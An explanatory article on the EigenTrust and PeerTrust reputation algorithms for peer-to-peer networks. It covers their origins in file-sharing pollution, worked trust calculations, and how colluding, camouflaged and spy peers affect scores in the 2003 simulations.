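# EigenTrust and PeerTrust: how peer-to-peer networks compute trust, and how malicious peers defeat it

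## Why peer-to-peer networks score their members

EigenTrust and PeerTrust are two methods for estimating which members of a peer-to-peer network deserve trust. In such a network, the members' computers exchange files or services directly, without a central server, and each member, or peer, both provides and requests them. Peers rate one another after a transaction, and both methods turn these ratings into scores that a peer can consult before deciding whom to deal with. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) presents a method meant to reduce the number of fake files that people downloaded from file-sharing networks. *PeerTrust* (Xiong and Liu, 2004) addresses a wider range of communities, including online marketplaces.

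### File sharing among strangers

Napster, the leading file-sharing service until US courts effectively shut it down in 2001, kept a central index of who held which song. Gnutella, which appeared in March 2000, had no central index and no operator. A peer looking for a file sent a query to the few peers it was connected to. Each searched its own files and passed the query to its own connections, until a counter in the message ran out. A peer that had the file sent its network address back along the same path, and the requester downloaded the file directly from that address.

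The requester in this exchange could not check who the provider was or what the file contained. The security researcher Seth McGann pointed this out in *Self-Replication Using Gnutella*, posted to a public mailing list on 9 May 2000. McGann explained that a malicious peer could answer every query it received and rename its file to match, so that a search for "crack" would bring up "crack.zip". A peer between the requester and the provider could also replace the provider's address with its own, fetch the genuine file, infect it and pass it on. McGann was most troubled by the lack of accountability. The administrator of a website can remove a harmful file, and Napster could disable a user's account, but anyone could join Gnutella, and a peer's only name there was an identifier that its own software supplied.

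A worm that exploited Gnutella appeared about three weeks later. When a user ran the script, called VBS.Gnutella, it copied itself into the Gnutella program folder under names such as "Nirvana.mp3.vbs" and "Gnutella upgrade.vbs". According to the antivirus company F-Secure, it then edited the program's settings file so that Gnutella would share that folder and scripts of this type. The victim's computer then offered the worm to other people whose searches matched one of the names. The papers on EigenTrust and PeerTrust both cite this worm, though it seems to have done little harm. A *ZDNet* report that Webster (2000) relayed in June called it benign in practice, and the security firm Trend Micro had received no reports of public infections. The weakness remained, however, and in February 2001 Kaspersky's *Gnutella Users Warning* (2001) announced another worm, Mandragore, on the same network.

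Decoys were much more common than worms. A decoy is one kind of inauthentic file, meaning a file that is fake, tampered with or unusable. Some came from firms such as Overpeer, which record companies hired to flood the networks with spoiled copies of new songs, in the hope that frustrated users would give up file sharing. A popular technique was to insert tens of seconds of noise into the middle of a song. In the spring of 2004 Liang, Kumar and colleagues, in *Pollution in P2P File Sharing Systems*, measured how common spoiled copies were on KaZaA, then the largest such network, with more than three million active users on a typical day. Their software took under an hour to query most of the network's 20,000 or more supernodes, the better-connected peers that index the files of others. For many popular recent songs more than half of the copies were spoiled, while older songs were hardly affected.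 Users unintentionally made the problem worse, because a downloaded decoy went into their own shared folder and spread from there.

### Why score peers and not files

A record attached to a peer covers whatever that peer offers next, under any file name. A warning attached to one bad file does not cover the next, and Kamvar and colleagues argued that a malicious peer can produce a practically unlimited number of bad files as long as it remains in the network. KaZaA, for example, identified files by a signature computed over the whole file, so a decoy with slightly different content counted as a new version, and a warning about the old version did not carry over. Liang and colleagues also found that KaZaA's own rating system was ineffective at identifying spoiled files.

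This argument assumes that a peer finds it harder to replace its identity than to replace a file, which causes trouble for both schemes later on. If a peer can easily create a new identity, it can return immediately after a ban, and the advantage of scoring peers largely disappears. A single bad file is also weak evidence of bad intent, because people accidentally truncate songs when copying them from a CD, and honest users pass on decoys they have not yet listened to. A useful score therefore has to rest on many transactions.

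Scores can also encourage peers to contribute. Kamvar and colleagues cited measurements of Gnutella in which fewer than 7% of peers provided over half of the files and up to 25% shared nothing. If peers can earn a high score only by sharing authentic files, and a high score brings faster downloads or better connections, peers that share nothing have a reason to start.

### Ratings, trust and reputation

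*Reputation-Based Trust Management in Peer-to-Peer Systems* (Mekouar, Iraqi and Boutaba, 2010) describes two steps that scoring adds to an ordinary download. The requester still sends a query and receives a list of peers that have the file, but it uses their scores to choose among them. After the download, it rates the provider, and the rating affects later scores.

Researchers in this field usually separate trust, which is one party's confidence in another for a given purpose, from reputation, which is the community's overall opinion of someone. In their 2007 technical report *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru judge a reputation system by how accurately its scores predict the quality of future dealings. EigenTrust and PeerTrust do not follow this usage strictly. In EigenTrust, a local trust value is one peer's record of its own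 dealings with another, while a global trust value is a single score that is the same for every observer, which makes it effectively a reputation.

The obvious model in the early 2000s was the auction site eBay. Buyers and sellers there rated each other +1, 0 or −1 after each sale, and a member's reputation was the sum of these ratings over the last six months. Xiong and Liu objected that this sum still rises for a trader who cheats in one deal out of four. If such a trader completes forty deals and every partner rates truthfully, thirty ratings of +1 and ten of −1 give a total of 20. Because the sum depends on the number of deals as well as on honesty, an honest trader with ten deals in the same period has a total of 10 and looks half as reputable as the cheat.

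Dividing by the number of deals fixes this fault, since the cheat then averages 0.5 and the honest trader 1, but it leaves the other faults on Xiong and Liu's list. An average still counts a dishonest rating as much as an honest one. It also gives a sale worth a few dollars the same weight as one worth thousands, so a seller can build a good reputation on small deals and then cheat on a large one. It gives no one a reason to submit ratings, either. In practice, the ratings may also be skewed. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) cites research on eBay that found feedback overwhelmingly positive and largely reciprocal, partly because users feared retaliation.

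At its lowest level, EigenTrust computes one peer's local trust in another as the number of satisfactory downloads from that peer minus the number of unsatisfactory ones. A busy provider that cheats a quarter of the time can therefore still build up a positive score with peers that download from it regularly.

eBay could at least add up everyone's ratings in one place. A peer in a network like Gnutella has only its own records at hand, and in a large network it has never dealt with most of the others. It could ask a few acquaintances, but then it learns about only a small part of the network. It could ask everybody, but then every download sets off a flood of messages. According to Kamvar and colleagues, each earlier scheme for peer-to-peer networks suffered from one of these two drawbacks.

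Their answer builds on transitive trust, which means trusting the opinions of those who have served you well. In the simplest case, given by Mekouar and colleagues, Alice has never met Claire, but Alice trusts Bob and Bob trusts Claire. Alice asks Bob about Claire, then forms a view of her from Bob's trust in Claire and her own trust in Bob. If Alice asks several acquaintances, she can weight each opinion by how much she trusts its source, and the acquaintances can consult their own acquaintances.

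How well this works depends on whether peers that provide good files also give honest ratings. Kamvar and colleagues thought it likely. Xiong and Liu accepted that untrustworthy peers tend to lie in their ratings to hide their own behaviour, but they were less sure that peers who provide good service rate others honestly. They considered it possible, though uncommon, for a peer to provide excellent service and still file malicious ratings against its competitors. A score built on service records would give that peer's ratings a lot of weight.

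### What a scheme has to withstand

Kamvar and colleagues set five goals for any reputation system in a peer-to-peer network:

- The peers themselves define and enforce the rules, without a central authority.
- Peers stay anonymous, so that a reputation belongs to an opaque identifier such as a user name and not to an external identity such as a network address.
- Newcomers get no advantage from being new, so that a peer with a bad record gains nothing by changing its identifier.
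- The system adds little computation, storage and message traffic.
- The scores hold up against malicious collectives, groups of peers that know one another and work together to subvert the system.

The second and third goals conflict, because the less information a network has about who is behind an identifier, the harder it is to recognize a newcomer as an old offender. Mekouar and colleagues list EigenTrust, Gnutella and KaZaA as systems with weak identities that are open to offenders rejoining under new identifiers.

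A network without a central authority also needs a way to decide where ratings and scores are stored. Both schemes use a distributed hash table, in which a fixed function maps each key, such as a file name or a peer's identifier, to a point in an abstract space. Each peer stores the data for the points in its own region of that space. Any peer that knows a key can therefore compute the corresponding point and route a request to the peer that stores its data, typically in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the network's size.

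Attackers can go after the scores in several ways:

- In self-promotion, an attacker falsely raises its own score, for example with invented positive ratings.
- In slander, an attacker files false negative ratings to lower the score of another peer.
- In collusion, several peers coordinate their behaviour, most simply by rating one another highly.
- In a Sybil attack, one party controls many fake identities, and so can collude without any partners.
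- In whitewashing, a peer drops an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one.
- A peer can also build a reputation in order to exploit it, by behaving well until its score is high and then starting to cheat; the literature calls such a peer a traitor.

These terms largely follow Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, who revised their report for a journal as *Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (2009). They sort attacks by the attacker's goal into five classes: self-promotion, whitewashing, slander, orchestrated attacks that combine several of these, and denial of service, which stops the system from computing or delivering scores. Collusion and Sybil attacks are not separate classes, because they are methods that can serve any of the five goals. The journal version also broadens whitewashing to include any trick that repairs a damaged reputation, and it discusses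 traitors under that heading. The list above uses the narrower sense, as does ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. In November 2026, Prost adapted the classification for a proposed scientific publishing network and added threats such as the sale of identities with good reputations.

A defence against one of these attacks can make another easier. If a few negative ratings can sharply lower a peer's score, the network punishes cheats quickly, but a small group of slanderers can ruin an honest peer's score. Requiring more negative ratings makes slander less effective but lets cheats last longer. A scheme that ignored negative ratings altogether would be immune to slander, but Hoffman and colleagues note that honest peers could not then warn others about a peer that was promoting itself.

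EigenTrust and PeerTrust differ mainly in how they weight ratings. EigenTrust passes trust along chains of raters across the network until every peer has one global score, so a rater's influence grows with its own score. It also always returns some trust to a few pre-trusted peers, which are presumed honest. PeerTrust averages the ratings a peer has received, weighting each by the rater's credibility and, where the community needs it, by the context of the transaction. One variant uses the rater's own trust value as its credibility, so like EigenTrust it relies on good providers being honest raters. The other bases credibility on how closely the rater's past ratings match those of the peer making the evaluation, so two peers with different experiences can compute different scores for the same provider, unlike in EigenTrust.

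## How EigenTrust turns ratings into one score per peer

EigenTrust computes global trust values that add up to 1 across the network. Each peer uses its download history to divide its trust among the peers that served it well, and the network combines these divisions into the global values. Kamvar and colleagues first describe the calculation as if a central server held all the ratings, then assign it to score managers, which are peers that compute and hold the scores of others.

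### From ratings to shares of trust

After each download, the peer that received the file rates the provider +1 or −1. A rating of −1 may mean that the file was inauthentic, or only that the transfer broke off. Peer i's local trust in peer j, written s(i,j), is the sum of these ratings, or satisfactory minus unsatisfactory downloads:

s(i,j) = sat(i,j) − unsat(i,j)

The network cannot simply add these values up across raters, because a peer can report any number it likes. A malicious peer could claim a local trust of one million in its accomplices and minus one million in honest peers, and so outweigh everyone else. EigenTrust therefore sets negative values to zero and divides each remaining value by the rater's total:

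c(i,j) = max(s(i,j), 0) / Σₘ max(s(i,m), 0)

Here max(s, 0) means the larger of s and 0, and the sum runs over all peers m. The result is peer i's normalised local trust in j. It lies between 0 and 1, and the values each rater assigns add up to 1.

For example, in a network of three peers, A has a local trust of 4 in B and 1 in C. B has a local trust of 3 in A and −2 in C. C has rated nobody.

- A's positive values add up to 5, so A gives 4/5 of its trust to B and 1/5 to C.
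- B's only positive value is the 3 for A, so A receives all of B's trust and C receives none. B's bad experience with C has vanished, exactly as if the two had never met.
- C has no ratings to divide, and the formula would divide zero by zero. EigenTrust makes such a peer give its trust to the pre-trusted peers. If A is the only one, A receives all of C's trust.

### Asking friends, then friends of friends

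Transitive trust, as when Alice judged Claire through Bob, now takes the form of a sum over all of peer i's acquaintances j. Peer i's second-hand trust in peer k is:

t(i,k) = Σⱼ c(i,j) c(j,k)

If B asks other peers about C in this way, it consults only A, because A has all of B's trust. A gives C a share of 0.2, so B's second-hand trust in C is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. B ends up with some trust in C despite having had two more bad downloads than good ones from it, because the formula counts ratings from the peers B trusts and leaves out B's own record with C. Kamvar and colleagues allow a peer to combine the final scores with its own local trust when it picks a provider, so B can still avoid C in practice.

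Peer i can then ask its friends' friends, and their friends in turn. In each round, every peer passes on trust in proportion to its shares. Because each rater's shares add up to 1, the total stays at 1 after every round. This is one reason EigenTrust normalises ratings this way, since rescaling all the scores in every round would be impractical in a large network.

After many rounds, peer i's view covers the whole network. If the ratings connect the peers in a suitable way, every peer arrives at the same list of scores, which is called the global trust.

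Another round would leave the list unchanged, so each peer's score equals the sum, over everyone who trusts it, of the rater's score multiplied by the share of trust that the rater gives it. A list that keeps its proportions under such a step is an eigenvector, and the factor by which it grows or shrinks is its eigenvalue. Here the eigenvalue is 1, because passing trust along doesn't change the total. No other eigenvalue is larger, so this is the principal eigenvector, from which EigenTrust takes its name. It is the "left" eigenvector because the sum runs over a peer's raters. Summing over the peers that a rater trusts would be useless, because giving everyone the same score would always be a solution.

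A's score depends on B's and B's depends on A's, so EigenTrust repeats the rounds until the scores stop changing. This procedure is called power iteration, or the power method.

Global trust can also be understood without algebra, as the fraction of time a visitor spends at each peer during a long random walk. The visitor chooses each next stop with probabilities equal to the current peer's normalised local trust. From A, the visitor goes to B four times out of five and to C otherwise. The visitor ends up most often at peers that are trusted by other frequently visited peers.

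Kamvar and colleagues took this picture from PageRank, the method Google's founders devised to rank web pages, in which a "random surfer" clicks from page to page. The basic surfer follows every link on a page with equal probability, while EigenTrust's visitor is more likely to go to peers with better records. Prost classes both methods as "flow models".

However, the walk can fail in two ways. In the three-peer network, B and C both send the visitor back to A. A visitor who starts at A is there after every even number of steps and never after an odd number, so the probabilities do not settle. If all three peers start with equal scores, A's score still alternates between 1/3 and 2/3 forever. A visitor can also get stuck among peers that trust only one another, which is how a malicious collective would trap trust.

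### What the pre-trusted peers do

EigenTrust addresses both problems with pre-trusted peers. Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing the network's designers and first users, since they have less motive to destroy what they built. A list p assigns each pre-trusted peer an equal share and every other peer zero. In the example, A is the only pre-trusted peer, so p is (1, 0, 0). The algorithm uses this list in three places.

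EigenTrust starts the calculation from p instead of from equal scores. According to Kamvar and colleagues, the scores generally converge faster this way when malicious peers are present. With the restart described below, the starting point affects the speed but not the final scores.

The list is also the default for peers that trust nobody, such as C, whether because they have never downloaded anything or because all their experiences have been bad. PageRank has a similar problem with pages that contain no links, such as many PDF files. Langville and Meyer (2004), in *Deeper Inside PageRank*, report that such pages make up 80% of some collections. PageRank usually sends the surfer from these pages to any page at random. EigenTrust instead sends its visitor to a pre-trusted peer, which keeps unknown peers from collecting trust that nobody meant to give them.

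Finally, the list determines where the restart leads. In every round EigenTrust takes a fixed fraction of all trust, the restart weight a, and returns it to the pre-trusted peers. The full update is:

t(k+1) = (1 − a) **C**ᵀ t(k) + a p

In this formula t(k) is the list of scores after round k, and **C** (in bold, unlike peer C) is the table of all normalised local trust values. The raised T means that the table is turned on its side, so that the calculation adds up what each peer receives. For a single peer i in a network of n peers, the formula becomes:

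tᵢ(k+1) = (1 − a) [c(1,i) t₁(k) + … + c(n,i) tₙ(k)] + a pᵢ

At every step, the visitor now has probability a of jumping back to a pre-trusted peer. These jumps let the visitor leave any closed group and break the repeating pattern that kept the three-peer network from settling.

In the example with a = 0.2, all trust starts with A. In the first round, A passes on 80% of it, so B receives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and C receives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The remaining 0.2 returns to A through the restart. In the second round, B and C each pass 80% of their trust to A. This gives A 0.64, and the restart adds 0.2, for a total of 0.84.

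| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.640 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.840 | 0.128 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.328 | 0.538 | 0.134 |
| 4 | 0.738 | 0.210 | 0.052 |
| Final scores | 0.556 | 0.356 | 0.089 |

B's score is four times C's because A, the only peer that trusts either of them, gives B four times as much trust as it gives C. A has the highest score partly because every other peer in this tiny network trusts it. In the simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, pre-trusted peers scored above average but rarely had the highest scores.

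Each peer's final score also equals a weighted sum over chains of ratings that start at a pre-trusted peer. A chain of n ratings has a weight of a(1 − a)ⁿ, so with a = 0.2 the weights are 0.2 for the pre-trusted peer itself, 0.16 for the peers it trusts, 0.128 for the peers they trust, and so on. Chains of up to four ratings account for about two thirds of all trust. A peer has a score of zero if no chain of positive ratings leads to it from a pre-trusted peer.

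When the restart leads only to a few peers, the visitor never reaches any other peer that nobody trusts. The scores still converge, and that peer's score stays at zero. This corrects a detail in the original paper, where Kamvar and colleagues write that the restart makes the network irreducible, meaning that the visitor can get from any peer to any other. That would be true if the restart could lead to every peer.

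The choice of a is a compromise between relying on the ratings and relying on the pre-trusted peers. In the three-peer network, raising a from 0.2 to 0.5 changes the scores to 0.667, 0.267 and 0.067. At a = 1, the pre-trusted peers would hold all the trust and the ratings would have no effect. Kamvar and colleagues require only that a be less than 1, and they do not report the value they used in their simulations.

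Recent descriptions of EigenTrust fill this gap with PageRank's conventions. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives about 0.85 as the typical value of 1 − a, which makes a about 0.15, and replaces p with a list that gives every peer an equal share. *Zoo of Centralities* (2025), a catalogue of measures for ranking the members of a network, leaves out the restart.

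If the restart and the default for C both spread trust equally over the three peers, with a still at 0.2, C's score rises from 0.089 to 0.184, because every peer now receives some trust whether or not it has earned it. Kamvar and colleagues called the pre-trusted peers essential and warned that they must not include any member of a malicious collective. An experiment that uses equal shares and calls its method EigenTrust is therefore testing a weaker version.

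### How quickly the scores settle

In the example, A's score starts 0.444 above its final value, then falls to 0.356 below it, then rises to 0.284 above it. Each gap is 0.8 times the size of the one before. At this rate, A's score takes 28 rounds to come within 0.001 of its final value.

No network can converge more slowly than this for the same restart weight. Suppose two different lists of scores go through one round each. The restart adds the same amounts to both, so they can differ only in the trust that peers pass on, which is the fraction 1 − a of the total. Each peer's shares add up to 1, so passing trust along can cancel differences between the lists but cannot enlarge them. The final scores do not change from round to round, so each round shrinks any other list's distance from them to at most 1 − a times its previous size.

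Taher Haveliwala and Sepandar Kamvar expressed this result in terms of eigenvalues in a 2003 report on PageRank. Any starting list is a mixture of the principal eigenvector and other components, and each round multiplies each component by its own eigenvalue. Among the other components, the one with the second-largest eigenvalue fades most slowly, so it determines how quickly the list converges. Haveliwala and Kamvar proved that the size of this eigenvalue is at most 1 − a. Nussbaum (2003), in *Notes on the Second Eigenvalue of the Google Matrix*, derived the same bound more simply from a formula Roland Dobrushin published in 1956. The proof does not assume that the visitor can reach every peer, so it also covers EigenTrust's restart to a few chosen peers.

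A network reaches the bound if it contains two or more groups that trust only their own members. The web contains such groups, so *Extrapolation Methods for Accelerating PageRank Computations* (Kamvar, Haveliwala and colleagues, 2003) puts the web's second eigenvalue at exactly 1 − a. The three-peer network instead reaches the bound because its trust moves back and forth between A and the other two peers. This produces an eigenvalue of −0.8, and the minus sign makes the scores alternate.

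The bound does not depend on the size of the network. With a = 0.2, 62 rounds are enough to reduce any error by a factor of one million, and with a = 0.15, 86 rounds are enough. The number of rounds matters more in a peer-to-peer network than on a single computer, because every round requires the peers to exchange messages.

Real calculations often need fewer rounds. When Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network of 1,000 peers, the changes in scores from one round to the next became insignificant after fewer than 10 rounds. With a = 0.15, the bound would allow a fifth of the original error to remain after 10 rounds, so the bound alone does not explain this speed. Without the value of a used in the simulation, we cannot tell how much of the speed came from the restart and how much from the pattern of ratings.

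Their standard was also loose, since it only required a curve to flatten visibly. Wu and Konstantinidis (2026), in *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation*, ran EigenTrust on ratings from two marketplaces for Bitcoin traders, with 5,881 and 3,783 members, until the scores changed by less than one millionth per round. This took 47 rounds and about 0.3 seconds on each network. PageRank took 50 rounds on each. For both methods, the matching counts across the two networks fit the theory that the number of rounds depends on the restart weight, not the number of members.

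### What the normalisation loses and gains

Dividing local trust into shares discards much of what the raters know, most obviously their distrust. A bad download counts as long as the overall record remains positive. If A receives one inauthentic file from B, its local trust in B falls from 4 to 3 and B's share falls from 0.8 to 0.75. Once the record falls to zero, further bad downloads have no effect. In the example, raising B's local trust in C from 0 to +1 raises C's final score from 0.089 to 0.149, but lowering it to −2 or even −2,000 leaves the score at 0.089.

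Kamvar and colleagues accepted that their normalised values do not distinguish a stranger from a peer with a bad record, because the method still performed well in their simulations. A peer that sends only inauthentic files earns no positive local trust from honest peers, so its score stays near zero even without negative scores. The missing distinction matters more for peers that behave well towards some and badly towards others. In 2026, Wu and Konstantinidis still listed the lack of support for distrust among the weaknesses of existing trust models.

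EigenTrust discards the rate of failure even earlier, when it subtracts bad downloads from good ones. *EigenTrust++* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2012) compares three providers. The first has delivered 10,000 satisfactory and 9,980 unsatisfactory downloads, the second 100 and 80, and the third 20 and none. The local trust in each is 20. A peer that has rated only these three gives each a third of its trust, although the first fails almost half the time and the third has never failed.

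Fan and colleagues replace the difference between good and bad ratings with the fraction of downloads that were satisfactory. The three providers then receive 24%, 27% and 49% of the rater's trust, which is still a high share for the first. Wu and Konstantinidis instead divide the difference by the sum of good and bad ratings. Their formula separates the providers much more sharply, giving them roughly 0.1%, 10% and 90%.

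Both corrections ignore how much evidence there is. A provider with a single satisfactory download gets the same value as one with a thousand and no failures. EigenTrust's plain difference grows with each satisfactory download, so it is harder for a provider to earn a large share of someone's trust with one good file.

The shares also have no absolute meaning. *Flow-based reputation* (Simone, Škorić and Zannone, 2012) illustrates this with a buyer, Alice, who has rated three sellers 1,000 times each. The example allows neutral ratings, which count as zero.

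| Seller | First case | Second case | Share of Alice's trust in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 1 positive, 999 neutral | 100 positive, 900 neutral | 0.1 |
| Charlie | 9 positive, 991 neutral | 900 positive, 100 neutral | 0.9 |
| David | 100 neutral, 900 negative | 200 positive, 600 neutral, 200 negative | 0 |

Charlie gets the same share in both cases, although he has pleased Alice nine times in a thousand in one and nine hundred times in the other. David's totals in the two cases are −900 and 0, and EigenTrust turns both into zero.

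The global scores have the same limitation. They can show that one provider is more trusted than another, but not that either is good enough, because they always add up to 1. In a network of 1,000 peers, the average score is 0.001 whether nearly all the peers are honest or nearly all cheat. If the network doubles in size, the average falls by half even if nobody's behaviour changes.

How serious this is depends on the use. A peer choosing among several offers of the same song needs only a ranking. But Simone and colleagues point out that a buyer in a marketplace would rather deal with an honest seller than with the most trustworthy member of a dishonest group. They propose a measure that runs from 0 for very bad to 1 for very good, with 0.5 as neutral, so that negative ratings keep their effect. *Absolute Trust* (2016) averages the opinions about a peer, giving more weight to more competent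 raters, so the score does not shrink merely because the network grows.

In return for these losses, EigenTrust limits the influence of every rater. A peer that reports a local trust of one million in an accomplice gives it a share of at most 1, the same share that a single positive rating would give if the peer trusted nobody else. The trust the accomplice receives also depends on the rater's own score. In the example, C holds 0.089 of all trust, so it can pass on no more than 0.8 × 0.089 = 0.071 in a round, whatever it reports.

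The same rule limits the harm from false negative ratings. A malicious peer that files a thousand of them against an honest peer only withholds its own trust, and the victim keeps the trust that others give it. But the limit applies to each rater separately and does not stop a group from passing the same trust around among its members.

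## How EigenTrust holds up against groups of malicious peers

When the members of a malicious collective give all their trust to one another, any trust that enters the group stays there until the restart removes it. The group's final share of trust depends on how much trust outsiders give it and on the restart weight a. Researchers later found collusion in the records of Maze, a Chinese file-sharing network.

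### How a collective traps trust

In an example network of four peers with a = 0.2, A is the only pre-trusted peer, and it trusts only B. B gives 0.8 of its trust to A and 0.2 to X, which has sent B some good files. X and Y form a collective, and each gives all its trust to the other. Y has never sent anyone a file.

| Final scores | A | B | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y trust only each other | 0.410 | 0.328 | 0.146 | 0.117 |
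| X gives all its trust to A instead | 0.519 | 0.415 | 0.066 | 0 |

By colluding, X and Y get 26% of all trust, even though B is the only other peer that trusts them and gives them just a fifth of its trust. X more than doubles its score, and the pair together holds about four times the trust X would have held without colluding.

A short calculation gives the size of the trap for any network. Let W be the total score of a group that contains no pre-trusted peer, and let f be the trust that outsiders direct to the group in each round, before the restart takes its cut. The members send all of W to one another, so W + f is on its way to the group. The restart diverts the fraction a of this to the pre-trusted peers. Once the scores have settled, the group must receive exactly what it already holds:

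W = (1 − a)(W + f)

Solving for W gives:

W = ((1 − a) / a) f

In the example, B directs 0.2 × 0.328 = 0.0656 to X. With a = 0.2, the multiplier is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so X and Y together hold 4 × 0.0656 = 0.262.

The formula does not include the number of members or the pattern of their ratings, so for the same f, a ring of a hundred colluding peers holds no more trust than a pair. The pattern only affects how the members share the total. X holds 56% of the pair's trust, the largest share any single member can hold at this restart weight if peers cannot rate themselves.

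A collective that receives nothing from outside holds nothing, however warmly its members rate one another. To gain anything, it has to obtain positive ratings from peers that themselves have some trust. It also loses by being generous. If the members give a share h of their trust to outsiders, the formula becomes:

W = (1 − a) f / (1 − (1 − a)(1 − h))

With a = 0.2 and h = 0.5, the multiplier drops from 4 to 1.33. A collective that tries to look normal by rating honest peers well therefore loses most of its gain, unless those ratings bring it more trust from outside.

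### What the restart weight changes

Without a restart, a visitor who reaches X never leaves X and Y. B sends the visitor to X one time in five, so the visitor eventually gets there, and X and Y end up with all the trust in the network. The table shows the same four peers' trust scores under other restart weights.

| Restart weight a | Multiplier (1 − a)/a | A | B | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
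| 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.562 | 0.337 | 0.101 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.410 | 0.328 | 0.262 |
| 0.15 | 5.7 | 0.355 | 0.302 | 0.342 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.284 | 0.256 | 0.460 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.180 | 0.171 | 0.649 |
| 0 | no limit | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Halving a from 0.2 to 0.1 more than doubles the multiplier, but the pair's share grows by less, from 26% to 46%. More trust stays with X and Y, so B has less to pass on, and f falls from 0.066 to 0.051.

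A high restart weight, a, protects the network better, but it reduces the trust that reaches peers far from the pre-trusted ones. Chains of five or more ratings carry a third of all trust at a = 0.2 and only 3% at a = 0.5. At a = 0.5, an honest peer whose good record is known only in a distant part of the network would therefore receive almost no trust for it.

The multiplier in the simulations by Kamvar and colleagues is unknown, like their value of a, but PageRank's usual 0.15 would make it 5.7.

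### The simulations of 2003

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on a small simulated file-sharing network. The standard setup had 60 ordinary good peers, 3 pre-trusted peers and 42 malicious ones, though most experiments changed the mix. Peers passed queries on for up to seven steps, as in Gnutella, and looked for files in 20 categories, some much more popular than others. Good peers sent an inauthentic file 5% of the time, to represent honest mistakes. A requester picked a provider at random, with probabilities proportional to global trust, and tried another if the file was inauthentic. Providers with a trust score of zero shared a 10% chance of being picked, so that newcomers could get started.

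The attackers had several advantages. A malicious peer joined with ten connections, all to the best-connected peers in the network, while an ordinary good peer started with two. It also responded to the most popular 20% of the queries it received, which brought it many requests. The pre-trusted peers had ten connections as well and never went offline. Kamvar and colleagues wrote that their conclusions also held in the larger networks they tried, but gave no figures for them.

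The EigenTrust paper labels each threat model with a letter. In model A, malicious peers work independently. They always send inauthentic files and reverse their ratings, counting a bad download in the provider's favour. They therefore come to trust other malicious peers, but only those they happen to download from.

In model B, the malicious peers know one another from the start. They still send only inauthentic files, but each gives all its trust to the next member of a ring, so a visitor who enters the ring can leave only through the restart. When 40% of the peers were malicious, about 87% of downloads were inauthentic in a network that chose providers at random, compared with about 10% under EigenTrust. Requesters kept trying until they got a good copy, so they downloaded roughly seven bad files for every good one in the random network, and one bad file for every nine good ones with EigenTrust.

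Forming a ring gained the attackers almost nothing over working alone, as expected from the formula for W. Honest peers never rate such attackers positively, so f is zero and the ring has nothing to multiply. Kamvar and colleagues attributed the remaining 10% of bad downloads mostly to honest mistakes. The chance of selection reserved for providers with a score of zero probably contributed too. They also reported that without pre-trusted peers, the same ring greatly raised its members' scores.

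The claim that EigenTrust works even when 70% of the network forms a malicious collective is based on the experiments with models A and B, which went up to that percentage. The simulation assumed, however, that the network computes every score correctly. In practice some score managers may be malicious, so a majority vote among them settles disagreements. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledged that a collective with more than 40% of the peers could influence the outcome of these votes, but thought a single collective of that size unlikely except in a Sybil attack.

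#### Camouflage

Malicious peers in model C also rate one another highly, but they send some authentic files to win trust from honest peers. Of the 73 peers in the test network, 20 (27%) were malicious and 53 were good, including the 3 pre-trusted peers. The attackers did the most harm when half of their files were authentic. In that case, 28% of all downloads were inauthentic.

The peak probably lies near one half because good and bad downloads cancel out in local trust. A peer that sends mostly bad files eventually loses its positive record with everyone who keeps downloading from it, while one that sends mostly good files keeps its record but does less damage. Over a short period, a peer that sends mostly bad files can still have a positive record by luck. For example, if a requester has downloaded only once from a peer that sends 30% authentic files, its record of that peer has a 30%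 chance of being positive.

The paper is inconsistent about what f, the percentage varied in this experiment, measures (it is unrelated to the f above). The definition of model C makes it the share of inauthentic files, while the description of the experiment makes it the share of authentic ones. The published counts fit the second reading. At f = 30%, the malicious peers provided 1,850 authentic files and 5,000 inauthentic ones, so about 27% of their files were authentic.

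Kamvar and colleagues argued that camouflage requires attackers to upload many good files. Once more than 20% of the files they sent were authentic, any further increase required more extra good uploads than it produced extra bad downloads. How much this deters an attacker depends on the motive. A decoy firm such as Overpeer defeats its own purpose whenever it hands out a working copy, but a trader who wants to cheat occasionally loses nothing by making honest sales in between.

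#### Spies

Model D has two types of malicious peer. Spies send only authentic files and earn trust as good peers do. They then give all of that trust to accomplices, which behave as in model B and send only inauthentic files.

A small change to the four-peer example shows the effect. Suppose B's 0.2 goes to a spy, Z, which gives all its trust to X. Z ends up with a score of 0.052, while X and Y together have 0.210, four times Z's score, without either having to send a good file. Bad downloads can't expose Z because it never causes any.

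The experiment had 63 good peers and 40 malicious ones, of which between 0 and 35 acted as spies. Kamvar and colleagues reported that attackers using spies caused about 5,000 inauthentic downloads by providing about 500 authentic uploads, compared with about 2,500 for the same number of uploads under camouflage. Elsewhere they said that 5,000 inauthentic downloads required 400 authentic uploads. They concluded that attackers would probably choose spying against a network that uses EigenTrust, though the network still did better than one that chose providers at random.

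This comparison overstates the spies' effectiveness, because their experiment had 40 malicious peers and the camouflage experiment had 20. Both strategies produced about 125 bad downloads per attacker, but the spy strategy needed only half as many good uploads per attacker.

Kamvar and colleagues describe one mix of malicious peers as attractive for attackers, with only around 100 authentic uploads. In their list, that mix has 40 ordinary malicious peers and no spies. Ordinary malicious peers never send an authentic file, so the numbering is probably off by one and the description refers to the mix with a single spy.

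### Repeat tests by other researchers

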